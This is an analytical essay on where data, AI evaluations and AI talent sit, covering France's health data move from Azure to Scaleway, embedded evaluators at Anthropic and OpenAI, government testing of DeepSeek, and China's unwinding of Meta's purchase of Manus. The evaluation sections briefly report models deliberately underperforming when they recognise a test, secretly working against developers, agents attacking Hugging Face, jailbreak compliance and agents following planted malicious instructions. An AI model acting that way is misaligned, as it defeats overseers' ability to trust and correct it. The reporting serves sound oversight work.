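Cloud companies often reply to worries about the CLOUD Act by offering encryption with keys that only the customer holds. If Microsoft doesn't have the key, it can obey an order only by handing over scrambled data. This works well for storage but less well for computing, because a chip normally has to decrypt records before it can analyse them or train a model on them, and whoever controls the machine could then read them. When Vilbœuf was asked whether the platform's data were also encrypted during processing, he didn't know.

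Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The data stay encrypted in memory, and a protected part of the chip decrypts them out of the cloud operator's view. The customer still has to trust the chip's maker, which is usually American. In May 2026 the platform listed confidential computing as something to experiment with.

Encryption does nothing about a second danger, which French politicians call the kill switch. An American supplier could stop sending software updates, on its own initiative or on orders from Washington. Vilbœuf pointed out that security updates would be the first to disappear. The various "sovereign" clouds on sale in Europe protect against the two dangers to different degrees:

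| Type of service | Examples | Could a US order reach the operator? | Who supplies the core software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American provider with European data centres | Azure, Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | Yes, through the parent company | The American provider |
| European operator using American software | Bleu (Microsoft's), S3NS (Google's) | Much less easily | An American company |
| European operator using its own and open-source software | Scaleway, OVHcloud | Much less easily | Mostly the operator |

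A European company with a large American business could still come under the CLOUD Act, which applies to companies under US jurisdiction.

France's cybersecurity agency issues a certificate, SecNumCloud, that is meant to settle these questions. It covers technical and physical security and requires providers to be protected from non-European law, partly through limits on foreign shareholdings. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary can't get it because its parent is American. According to the Assemblée nationale, providers must also give customers a contractual right to recover all their data. That should make the platform's next change of provider easier than this one.

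### Six years to change host

The government promised in 2020 to leave Microsoft. These are the main dates since the platform began:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | The platform completes its first study of how it could change host |
| 2020 | The government commits to leaving Microsoft |
| End of 2022 | The original deadline passes |
| May 2024 | A new law, known as SREN, requires protection from foreign law for sensitive state data in private clouds |
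| July 2025 | The government announces a tender for an interim copy of the main database |
| February 2026 | The platform drops the interim plan and invites cloud companies to bid for the whole job |
| April 2026 | The decree applying SREN takes effect, and the platform chooses Scaleway |
| End of 2026 or early 2027 | Scaleway is due to host a copy of the main database |

Plateforme des données de santé (2026) announced the choice of Scaleway, part of the French telecoms group Iliad, on 23 April, after a selection process of two and a half months. Hela Ghariani, the platform's new director, told the inquiry a few days later that eight companies had made offers and none met all of the roughly 350 requirements (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 33* (2026)). The platform and Scaleway would have to build some missing security features or find workarounds. Two of Scaleway's experts were to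 join the platform's developers.

The move is not finished, and in May the platform still described it as being analysed or developed. The platform needs a security audit, including a simulated attack on Scaleway's infrastructure, and the CNIL's authorisation before it can open the new database. Ghariani said the platform would keep Azure running for another 12 to 18 months so that no project has to stop. If she was counting from April 2026, the last projects would leave Azure between spring and autumn 2027.

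The first stage therefore gives the platform the full permanent copy of the main database that the CNIL wouldn't allow on Azure. Microsoft never had that copy, so this stage doesn't take the database away from it. Moving more than 250 live projects, with their software and permissions, is harder and comes afterwards.

The dates give a rough measure of how long it takes to relocate regulated data. The first stage comes about six years after the 2020 promise but only about a year after the February 2026 invitation to bid, and the whole move may take less than two years. Most of the six years passed before anyone had chosen a host.

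Officials say the French market wasn't ready. The platform reviewed it several times from 2019 onwards and kept finding gaps, and Ghariani said that important tools for managing access, encryption keys and software had appeared since 2023. The inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, suspected that an earlier study had favoured the American companies, because the French ones apparently hadn't been asked quite the same questions. Even the 2026 offers were incomplete, which partly supports the officials. But the platform accepted one of them, and it could perhaps have accepted an incomplete offer a year or two earlier.

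Politics also caused delays. The SREN law gave the government six months to issue its decree, but the government took almost two years. The Conseil d'État held that the plaintiffs couldn't rely on the law in the meantime. Guardans (2026) notes in *Are We Ready?* that three ministers each carried part of the risk and none could act alone.

Money was a minor obstacle. Azure cost the platform about €10.5 million from 2019 to February 2026, or roughly €1.6 million a year. At that rate, keeping Azure running alongside Scaleway for up to 18 months would add at most about €2.4 million.

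### Different standards for similar records

Legal requirements have tightened since Scaleway was chosen. In August 2026 the prime minister made version 3.2 of SecNumCloud compulsory for private clouds that host the state's most sensitive data (Boero, 2026, *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire*). Scaleway was still working towards the certificate when it won the contract, according to Compare the Cloud's *Scaleway picked as sovereign cloud host for France's Health Data Hub*. LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud* (2026) reported in September that two rivals, OVHcloud and Numspot, had obtained the certificate for new services.

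Private companies such as the booking service Doctolib face a looser rule and can keep patients' data with any host that has France's older health-hosting certificate. In April, 302 hosts had that certificate and about nine had SecNumCloud. Since a decree of March 2026, hosts of health data have to store them in the European Economic Area and tell customers how they deal with the risk of foreign access (AP-HP's *Décret n° 2026-209 du 24 mars 2026* (2026)). An American-owned host can meet both conditions. France's national audit office found in November that public hospitals' research databases, which have received €75 million of public money, don't always have the most protected kind of hosting either (Boero (2026), in *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux*).

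The EU's new rules for sharing health data across borders are less strict than France's. They require storage in Europe, with an exception for some hosts subject to foreign law. Ghariani, who took part in the earlier discussions, said that France couldn't get its stricter cloud requirements into the text. She expects the French authorities to refuse to send data to countries with weaker protection, and expects lawsuits when they do. Requiring SecNumCloud everywhere would end the inconsistency, but the nine qualified providers could hardly replace the 302 current ones quickly.

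### Moving the bytes

The transfer itself would take little of this time. Three kinds of data matter in AI development, and the formula for sending a file gives similar results for two of them. A training collection of 80 terabytes on a 10-gigabit link needs

80 × 10^12 × 8 ÷ 10^10 = 64,000 seconds

or about 18 hours. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes and need 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

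| Kind of data | Example | Time at 10 Gbps | What can keep it in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training collection | 80 TB of text, images and video | 18 hours | Licences, and privacy law for any personal data |
| Customer records | 67 million people at an assumed 1 MB each, 67 TB | 15 hours | Privacy law, hosting certificates, contracts |
| Model weights | 2 TB | 27 minutes | The developer's security rules, and export controls where they apply |

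The 1 MB per person is a guess. At ten times that size, the records would take about six days to send, still far less than six years. A slower line makes more difference. At 1 gigabit per second, sending the training collection would take a week, and flying it abroad on hard drives would be quicker.

A US order for a pretraining collection would reveal little, since much of it is public web text. A developer can also keep copies in several countries. Customer records are the hardest to move because patients, hospitals and regulators all have rights over them. Contracts also slow a move. The platform, for example, was committed to Microsoft until October 2026, and a private company that changes host may need to renegotiate with each of its customers.

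The risk is different for model weights, which their owner wants to keep secret from thieves and from any government that could force its way into a data centre. As with medical records, encryption alone is not enough, because the chips need readable weights to run the model. Confidential computing could therefore protect a developer's weights from a host state as well as a patient's records from a cloud company.

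Fine-tuning can also turn weights into regulated data. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators should judge each case. Anyone exporting a model fine-tuned on French medical records has to show that nobody could reasonably extract the patients' data from it.

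### China's rules on sending data abroad

China has one of the strictest localisation regimes among large economies. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as telecoms and power companies, must store personal information and "important data" that they collect in China inside the country. For everyone else, the requirements depend on what they want to send and how much. Under rules in force since March 2024, a company needs a security assessment from the Cyberspace Administration of China before it exports

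- any important data, a category that covers information whose leak could harm national security or the economy
- personal information about more than a million people in a calendar year
- sensitive personal information, such as health records, about more than 10,000 people in a year.

Smaller transfers of sensitive information usually need either a standard contract filed with the authorities or a certificate. Certification has had detailed rules since January 2026. Some transfers are exempt, including those needed to book a hotel abroad.

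Suppose a Chinese hospital group wants to fine-tune a model in Singapore on the records of 20,000 patients. At 10 MB per patient, the 200 GB of files would take under three minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second. The group needs the security assessment because it is sending data on more than 10,000 patients. The authorities have 45 working days, or about nine weeks, from accepting the application, and can take longer over complicated cases. An approval lasts three years, so the delay matters less for a hospital that sends similar records every month than for one that wants to run a single experiment.

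Chinese law also bars companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without the government's approval, which covers orders like those under the CLOUD Act. France has a similar conflict rule through European law, but China has gone further in controlling who runs the machines. Microsoft sells Azure in mainland China through 21Vianet, a Chinese company that operates the data centres and signs the contracts with customers. Bleu now offers a similar arrangement in France, but China has had one since 2014, before the French platform existed. The Chinese version still depends on Microsoft's software, so a kill switch would affect it as well.

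## METR's staff inside Anthropic and where models are evaluated

Frontier developers guard their unreleased models closely, so outsiders can usually evaluate one only on terms the developer accepts. Until recently, outside testers mostly logged in remotely shortly before a release. In October 2026 Anthropic gave workspace in its offices to six employees of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models.

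### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October and calls it employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees use company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories fixed in advance, but Anthropic also decides what falls into those categories.

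Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to read that material and publish their conclusions about the risks.

METR had already begun a similar assessment in August, on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) lists what Anthropic had given METR access to by the end of October: benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics, and researchers who could explain the numbers. One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most employees. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

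The access changed what METR could conclude. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI had sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. In a fuller report that it kept private, Anthropic was less sure, and METR calculated from the report's figures that one indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

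Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR their most capable internal models, and METR reported almost no redactions that were important to its conclusions. The two studies asked different questions, but developers are likely to redact more when an evaluator learns more about how they work.

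Anthropic has compared the six to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and lacks the legal authority of a bank examiner. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has, and that METR isn't independent enough by the standards of an audit. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges seems largely right about authority. Independence is harder to settle, but an evaluator fully under Anthropic's control would probably not have published the figure of 1.97.

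### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations. The table combines the organisations' own announcements with OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
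| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These assessors also work on the developer's premises. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* call for a secure on-site environment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that OpenAI supplies the devices and workspace and must approve each staff member. Transluce gets at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, the raw text of the models' reasoning, and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. It can't publish results about the internal model, but OpenAI's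 safety committee will get the full findings.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

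OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects the relationships to deepen. However, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a finding. The right to publish these limits is probably the most valuable term the assessors won, because it lets readers tell whether the assessors found nothing or OpenAI didn't let them look.

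### Five levels of access

Evaluations need different amounts of access, depending on the question.

| Access | What an evaluator can learn | Does distance matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What customers can get the model to do | No |
| A version without refusals | What the model knows but would normally decline to tell | No, though a leak would do more harm |
| Reasoning and internal logs | Whether the model deceives, and how it behaved in real use | Not technically |
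| Weights | How the model works inside, and what more training would add | Very little, if the developer agrees |
| Staff | How the company trains, monitors and makes decisions | Yes |

The first two levels use the same kind of connection, and distance matters little, as with other agents. A test run from London that calls a model in San Francisco 100 times would take about 9 seconds longer than one run near the model, and the evaluator can run hundreds of tasks at once.

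Testing a model for dangerous knowledge requires a version that doesn't refuse requests. If a model declines to help with a biological weapon, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is just refusing. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company has supplied such versions since well before the embedded pilots. It also gave some testers access to the models' reasoning, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming because it has recognized the test. The testers signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications.

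Logs are small. At about four bytes per token, 100,000 transcripts averaging 50,000 tokens come to 20 GB, which takes 16 seconds to send at 10 gigabits per second. A developer keeps them on its own machines to avoid revealing how it trains its models.

The 2 terabytes of a trillion-weight model would take longer to transfer, about 27 minutes, and the evaluator would need about 25 H100 chips just to hold the weights in memory. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, has said that repeating someone else's test may require the weights, according to EconoTimes. Developers of closed models rarely share the weights, so an evaluator who wants to study a model's internals has to bring the tools to the weights, as Goodfire will.

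Only contact with staff clearly suffers from distance. The working day in London ends about when it starts in San Francisco, and people say things at lunch that they wouldn't say on a scheduled video call. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots".

Whether an evaluation needs staff inside the company depends on the risk being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. An evaluator can measure a model's skill at chemistry from anywhere, but a remote evaluator has to rely on the company to learn how its engineers respond to an alarm.

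### Testing DeepSeek without asking

Evaluators can test open-weight models without the developer's permission. In autumn 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. CAISI ran the published weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service. It compared the models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other agencies.

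The main results were:

- On software engineering and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- With a common trick for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

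CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS, which restricts DeepSeek's access to chips, so it had some reason to welcome these results. Anyone who doubts them can rerun the public benchmarks. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights, which at one byte each need the memory of nine H100s. Two ordinary eight-chip servers would be enough, and at $4 per chip-hour they would cost $64 an hour to rent in any country that has them. Outsiders can't rerun the private benchmarks because they don't have access to the questions.

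The 94% also means less for an open model than it would for a closed one, because a little fine-tuning can strip the refusals out of downloaded weights. Even a perfect score would have meant limited protection. The comparison of skills is more informative. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that when DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it put the model three to six months behind the leaders. Outsiders with enough chips can test that claim themselves.

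Some tests are hard to run even with access to the weights. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested whether someone could fine-tune the model into a biological or cyber threat. It ran the training itself and asked outside groups to review the method, because few organisations beyond the large developers have the equipment and skill to do this kind of fine-tuning.

### Testing American models from London

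The UK AI Security Institute, based in London, tests closed American models. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside what is now its technology department, and it later opened an office in San Francisco. Parliament has not given it the power to demand a model, so its access depends on pledges companies made at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 and on later agreements with individual developers. In 2024 the government promised legislation on the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

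Developers have nonetheless voluntarily given outside evaluators extensive access. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart, now CAISI, jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors got early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates, and it listed both government institutes among its testers. OpenAI also said in September 2025 that it had given the British team a version without refusals and details of its biological safeguards. The team sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

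British officials can do most of this through a secure connection, with the weights staying in the United States. Developers cooperate partly because of what governments can offer, including classified knowledge about weapons that no private evaluator can match. That knowledge ties evaluation to a place more strongly than any technical constraint does. Officials with security clearance can't easily share a test about nuclear weapons with a foreign company, let alone publish it, so some tests will probably stay with the state that wrote them.

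A voluntary system is weak because a developer can refuse tests or agree to them too late for the results to affect a release. The institute can threaten the developer with little besides embarrassment and the loss of a useful partner.

### The EU can demand access

Among these evaluators, only the European Union has a legal power to gain access. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents supplied aren't enough to judge whether the developer complies, or when the office is investigating a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

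The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing. It can then request access to the model through its interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission has to give a purpose and a deadline in its request, and it may appoint outside experts to evaluate the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

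This power covers models that a developer puts on the EU market, wherever it trained them. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could use it from 2 August 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it has, because it doesn't have to announce requests for access. A formal evaluation within the first four months would have been quick, because under the law officials are expected to ask for documents first.

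The phrase "further appropriate technical means" could plausibly give the Commission broad technical access, including to internal logs, a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or even the weights, though a developer would probably contest access to the weights in court. The article doesn't clearly entitle the Commission to put six people in a developer's office in San Francisco for months. The Commission can send a company written questions, but that doesn't let it talk directly to employees who are worried. A voluntary arrangement like Anthropic's therefore gives an evaluator more access to a developer's staff than European law does.

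The Commission also has to find people who can do the testing. METR already gives the AI Office technical help, is a partner of the UK institute, and works with Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Secrecy and a small pool of experts

Developers have good reasons to keep sensitive material on their own equipment. METR has far less to spend on security than a company worth more than a trillion dollars. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. METR believes they got no sensitive information and treated both incidents as near-misses. METR (2026) describes a strict policy on confidential information, with six levels. At the most restricted levels, only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

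Because the material is secret, an evaluation has to take place on premises the developer controls, but these don't have to be in California. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in London, and either could set up a secure room there for British officials. The evaluators couldn't meet most of the engineers, who work in San Francisco, but could read the same logs. If a developer refused, the reason would be trust or cost.

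The shortage of evaluators is harder to get around. Placing six at each of ten frontier developers would take only 60 people, but they need to understand frontier training well enough to notice what a company has left out, and most people with that knowledge work for the companies. Anthropic's criteria exclude anyone who holds equity in the developer they evaluate, and OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods. These rules make sense, but they shrink the pool, so the same few organisations keep turning up. METR is inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, has tested models for both.

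Most of these experts live near San Francisco or London, which helps the American and British governments more than it helps the European Commission in Brussels. A country without such experts can still test DeepSeek's models with two rented servers and public benchmarks. For a closed model, it would have to rely on what METR or the British institute chose to publish after the developer had redacted it.

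## Manus and the attempt to move an AI company out of China

Skilled AI researchers, like evaluators, are scarce, and governments have begun trying to keep them at home. Manus, a company that makes an AI agent, shows how far a government can go. Its founders started it in China, moved it to Singapore in 2025 and sold it to Meta, the American owner of Facebook. In April 2026 China ordered the parties to undo the sale, and by September they had done so.

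### A company made of people and code

Xiao Hong founded Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, in 2022. According to *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), the company's first product was a browser extension that gave users several AI models in one place. The Manus agent followed in March 2025. Its core is a harness, which is software that surrounds a language model, breaks a task into steps, gives the model tools such as a browser, and tracks progress.

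At the launch, chief scientist Ji Yichao said that Manus ran on Anthropic's Claude and fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Manus was therefore not a frontier developer and had no large training run to relocate. Nearly all of the company's value was in its staff and code, which should have made it about as easy to move as an AI company can be.

### What moved to Singapore

The first pressure on Manus to leave China came from American rules. In late April 2025 the US investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round that valued the company at about $500 million. US rules had restricted American investment in Chinese AI since January, and the Treasury began to look into the deal. GMT8 Press' *Manus Exits China Market Amid $500 Million Valuation* says investors reportedly asked Manus to move its headquarters. Manus had another reason to leave, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sells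 its models to customers in China.

The move took about three months. Seasia's *Manus moves HQ to Singapore, cuts jobs in China* reports that Manus had 120 staff in China, transferred more than 40 core technical staff and laid off some of the others. These figures come from company statements to Chinese media. Butterfly Effect Pte, registered in Singapore, was now in charge of the business, which had grown out of companies registered in Beijing.

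Meta completed its purchase of Manus in late December for about $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain, that Manus would stop operating in China, and that most employees were already in Singapore, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

### What China did

On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the sale complied with the rules on export control, technology transfer and outbound investment. In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, summoned Xiao and Ji to Beijing. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that officials questioned the two men, who lived in Singapore, and then told them they could not leave China, though they could still travel within it.

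On 27 April, China issued a one-sentence order that prohibited the foreign acquisition and required the parties to withdraw from it. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), by the law firm O'Melveny, calls this the first time that China had used its investment review rules to unwind a completed deal. The order named the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, so the Singapore registration offered no obvious defence.

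Meta had said that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law", but it soon began to unwind the deal. From the start of June it barred Manus staff from its internal data systems, as The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reports. Manus became independent again on 1 September under its founders. Tencent and other earlier shareholders bought it back from Meta for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

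By October 2026 the position was roughly this:

| Part of the company | After the move and the sale | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Singapore | Singapore, with a Chinese joint venture under discussion |
| Owner | Meta | Earlier shareholders, and new investors led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital |
| Founders | Living in Singapore | Barred from leaving China in March, with a plan in August to lift the ban |
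| Core technical staff | Mostly in Singapore | No reported order to return |
| User data | Shared with Meta | Some of it deleted |

Beijing planned to let the founders travel once the separation was complete, and Xiao told staff he would soon be back in Singapore, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. No public report seems to confirm that either man has left.

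Manus raised more than $500 million in October at a reported valuation of $4 billion, about twice what Meta had paid. A Hong Kong listing will not begin before 2027, according to a source quoted in AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

### How a home state reaches people who have left

China had several ways to act on Manus, and each worked on something different.

Under China's **export control** rules, companies need permission to send listed technologies abroad, and copying source code to a server in Singapore can count as an export. Manus had no foundation model of its own, but lawyers cited in Caixin Global's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) think that its methods for planning, calling tools and learning users' preferences could fall under the list. One of them acknowledged that the evidence would be hard to establish. O'Melveny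 points out that export control gives regulators no power to reverse a change of ownership.

**Investment review** does give them that power. The rules date from 2021 and cover foreign investors who gain control of a business in sensitive fields, including "key technologies". *The Meta-Manus deal*, by the Beijing lawyer Zhou (2026), sets out the procedure. A preliminary review takes up to 15 business days, a general review up to 30 and a special review up to 60, or 21 weeks in all, and officials can extend the special review. They can then approve the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it, and can require the parties to restore the situation before the deal.

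These rules apply to foreign investment in China, so it is open to argument whether they cover the sale of a Singaporean company to an American one. Zhou argues that Chinese regulators look at substance over form. Engineers had developed the technology largely in China, the founders were Chinese, and the company had moved shortly before the sale. That is a plausible reading of broad rules, but the NDRC gave no reasons, so a founder can't tell which of these connections would have been enough. The NDRC might decide differently about a company that left earlier or wrote its code from scratch abroad.

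**Travel limits** apply to the person and work only inside the country, so officials couldn't have stopped Xiao at an airport in Singapore. They asked him to come to Beijing, and he came. Reports don't give his reasons, but a founder who refused would have risked never being able to visit China safely again. According to Fortune (2026), Beijing routinely stops people from leaving while it investigates them.

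Travel curbs on family members can affect people who work abroad. In September 2026 China extended its curbs to the spouses and children of people whose work it considers paramount to state security, according to *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, 2026). An engineer who takes a job in Singapore might have to leave a family behind. Nothing in the reporting suggests that officials used this kind of pressure on the Manus founders.

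An order from Beijing worked on two foreign companies because two of the people Meta had paid for were in China and couldn't leave, and because Meta had money at stake there. Meta runs no social network in China, but it attributed about $18 billion of its 2024 revenue, nine times the price of Manus, to customers there, mostly companies advertising to buyers abroad. Nobody has shown that China threatened this revenue, but Meta's managers would have known the figure.

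Singapore gave little help. Its government said that it respected other countries' security concerns and that Manus hadn't broken local law, according to Caixin. Fortune notes that TikTok and the fashion company Shein had earlier set up in Singapore too, without escaping the governments they were worried about.

The United States uses some of these tools too. Its export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to that person's country, even when this happens in the United States. In October 2022 it restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and some Americans working there left their jobs. But it doesn't use AI researchers' knowledge as grounds to stop them at the border.

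### What the order couldn't undo

Meta and Manus had worked together for about five months before Meta cut off access to its systems. When Meta announced the purchase in December, it described the two teams as "deeply integrated", according to CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster. In August Manus told some users that it would delete whatever they had generated since 29 December, the day Meta took over, and gave them until 23 August to make copies. Meta's engineers still have what they learned about how the agent works. Meta has since built its own agent, called Muse.

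China therefore recovered the company and its founders, but probably not all of the knowledge. The recovery could also make Manus lose access to one of the models it started with. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are more than half owned by Chinese ones, wherever they operate, and Tencent and the other Chinese investors may together hold that much of Manus.

The Edge Singapore reports that the founders have considered a joint venture in China, which would partly reverse their move while still letting them raise US dollars. They would have avoided the order by staying in China or by starting in Singapore. O'Melveny expects fewer sales of this kind. Because of the order, the next group of Chinese founders may also leave before writing any code, the opposite of what Beijing wants.

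### Where the researchers are

Good figures on frontier researchers are scarce because the companies don't publish staff lists. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, used authors at NeurIPS 2022, a leading AI conference, as a substitute. Among roughly the top 2%, 57% worked in the United States, 12% in China and 8% in Britain. 28% had earned their first degree in the United States and 26% in China, so China had educated more than twice as many of them as it employed. China's share of the jobs has probably grown since, and conference papers are a poor guide to companies that keep their best work secret.

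People who have settled don't move much. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were, a loss of slightly more than 2% a year. The sample excludes younger people, who move more easily, so it probably understates how many Chinese graduates now go home.

China also depends less on researchers returning from abroad than it used to. In April 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had been at an American institution.

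China's travel limits are meant to keep such people in the country. In early 2025 reporters learned that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. During 2026 the government restricted foreign travel for top AI staff in private companies, and on 15 September it introduced general rules that allow exit bans on citizens who endanger "industrial or technological security", as AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports. The new rules also cover people who break the rules on exporting technology, according to Pandey's *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans* (2026).

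These limits should work fairly well on researchers already in China, but they probably discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning. Someone at an American laboratory who is thinking of going back now has to consider that the whole family might not be able to leave again.

American policy has made entry harder instead. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, when the worker is outside the country. This is a small sum for a frontier developer. Meta paid $2 billion for a team of about 100 people, or about $20 million a person, and the fee is 0.5% of that. Universities and small companies are much more likely to give up on a candidate because of it. The fee doesn't apply to foreign students who change visas after an American degree, a route many researchers take. A bigger risk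 for the United States is that fewer students will come if they doubt they can stay.

### Google DeepMind in London

DeepMind, Britain's largest AI team, has stayed in London through more than a decade of foreign ownership. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it there in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. Google merged it with its own Brain team in 2023. Hassabis runs the combined Google DeepMind from London, although Google has far more chips in the United States than in Britain.

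Google's purchase of DeepMind moved ownership and profits to America, while most of the London staff kept working in the same office. Google had good reason to leave them there, since it had paid for a team and some members would have resigned if told to move to California. Hassabis has also said that in London DeepMind could hire graduates of strong universities who had few comparable employers nearby.

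That advantage has shrunk, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft now hire in London too. English law helps Google keep staff a little longer. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some DeepMind staff in Britain had contracts that kept them from joining a rival for up to a year, on full pay. California doesn't enforce most such clauses. When people leave, many stay in London. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to found a company there.

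Britain could now review a sale like Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind. Under a law in force since January 2022, buyers must notify the government before they take control of certain AI companies, and ministers can block or unwind a deal on national security grounds. They can't stop the founders from leaving the country. If Britain had blocked Google's purchase, DeepMind would have needed another source of money and chips, and some of its researchers might have gone to California as individuals.

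Google left DeepMind's team in place after buying the company, and could still use its work because the team can run its experiments remotely. Meta also left the Manus team in Singapore. The main difference is that Manus's founders had already moved their company out of China, which wanted to keep it.

### If AI does more of the research

Ties to people matter less if AI systems do more of the work. Most of METR's team at Anthropic already estimate that AI makes well-specified tasks go about twice as fast. If AI did half the work of a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, the laboratory could keep its old pace with 500 people. It could also keep all 1,000 and go up to twice as fast, if it had enough chips for the extra experiments. A developer in a race will usually choose speed, so the first effect is to increase research rather than cut staff.

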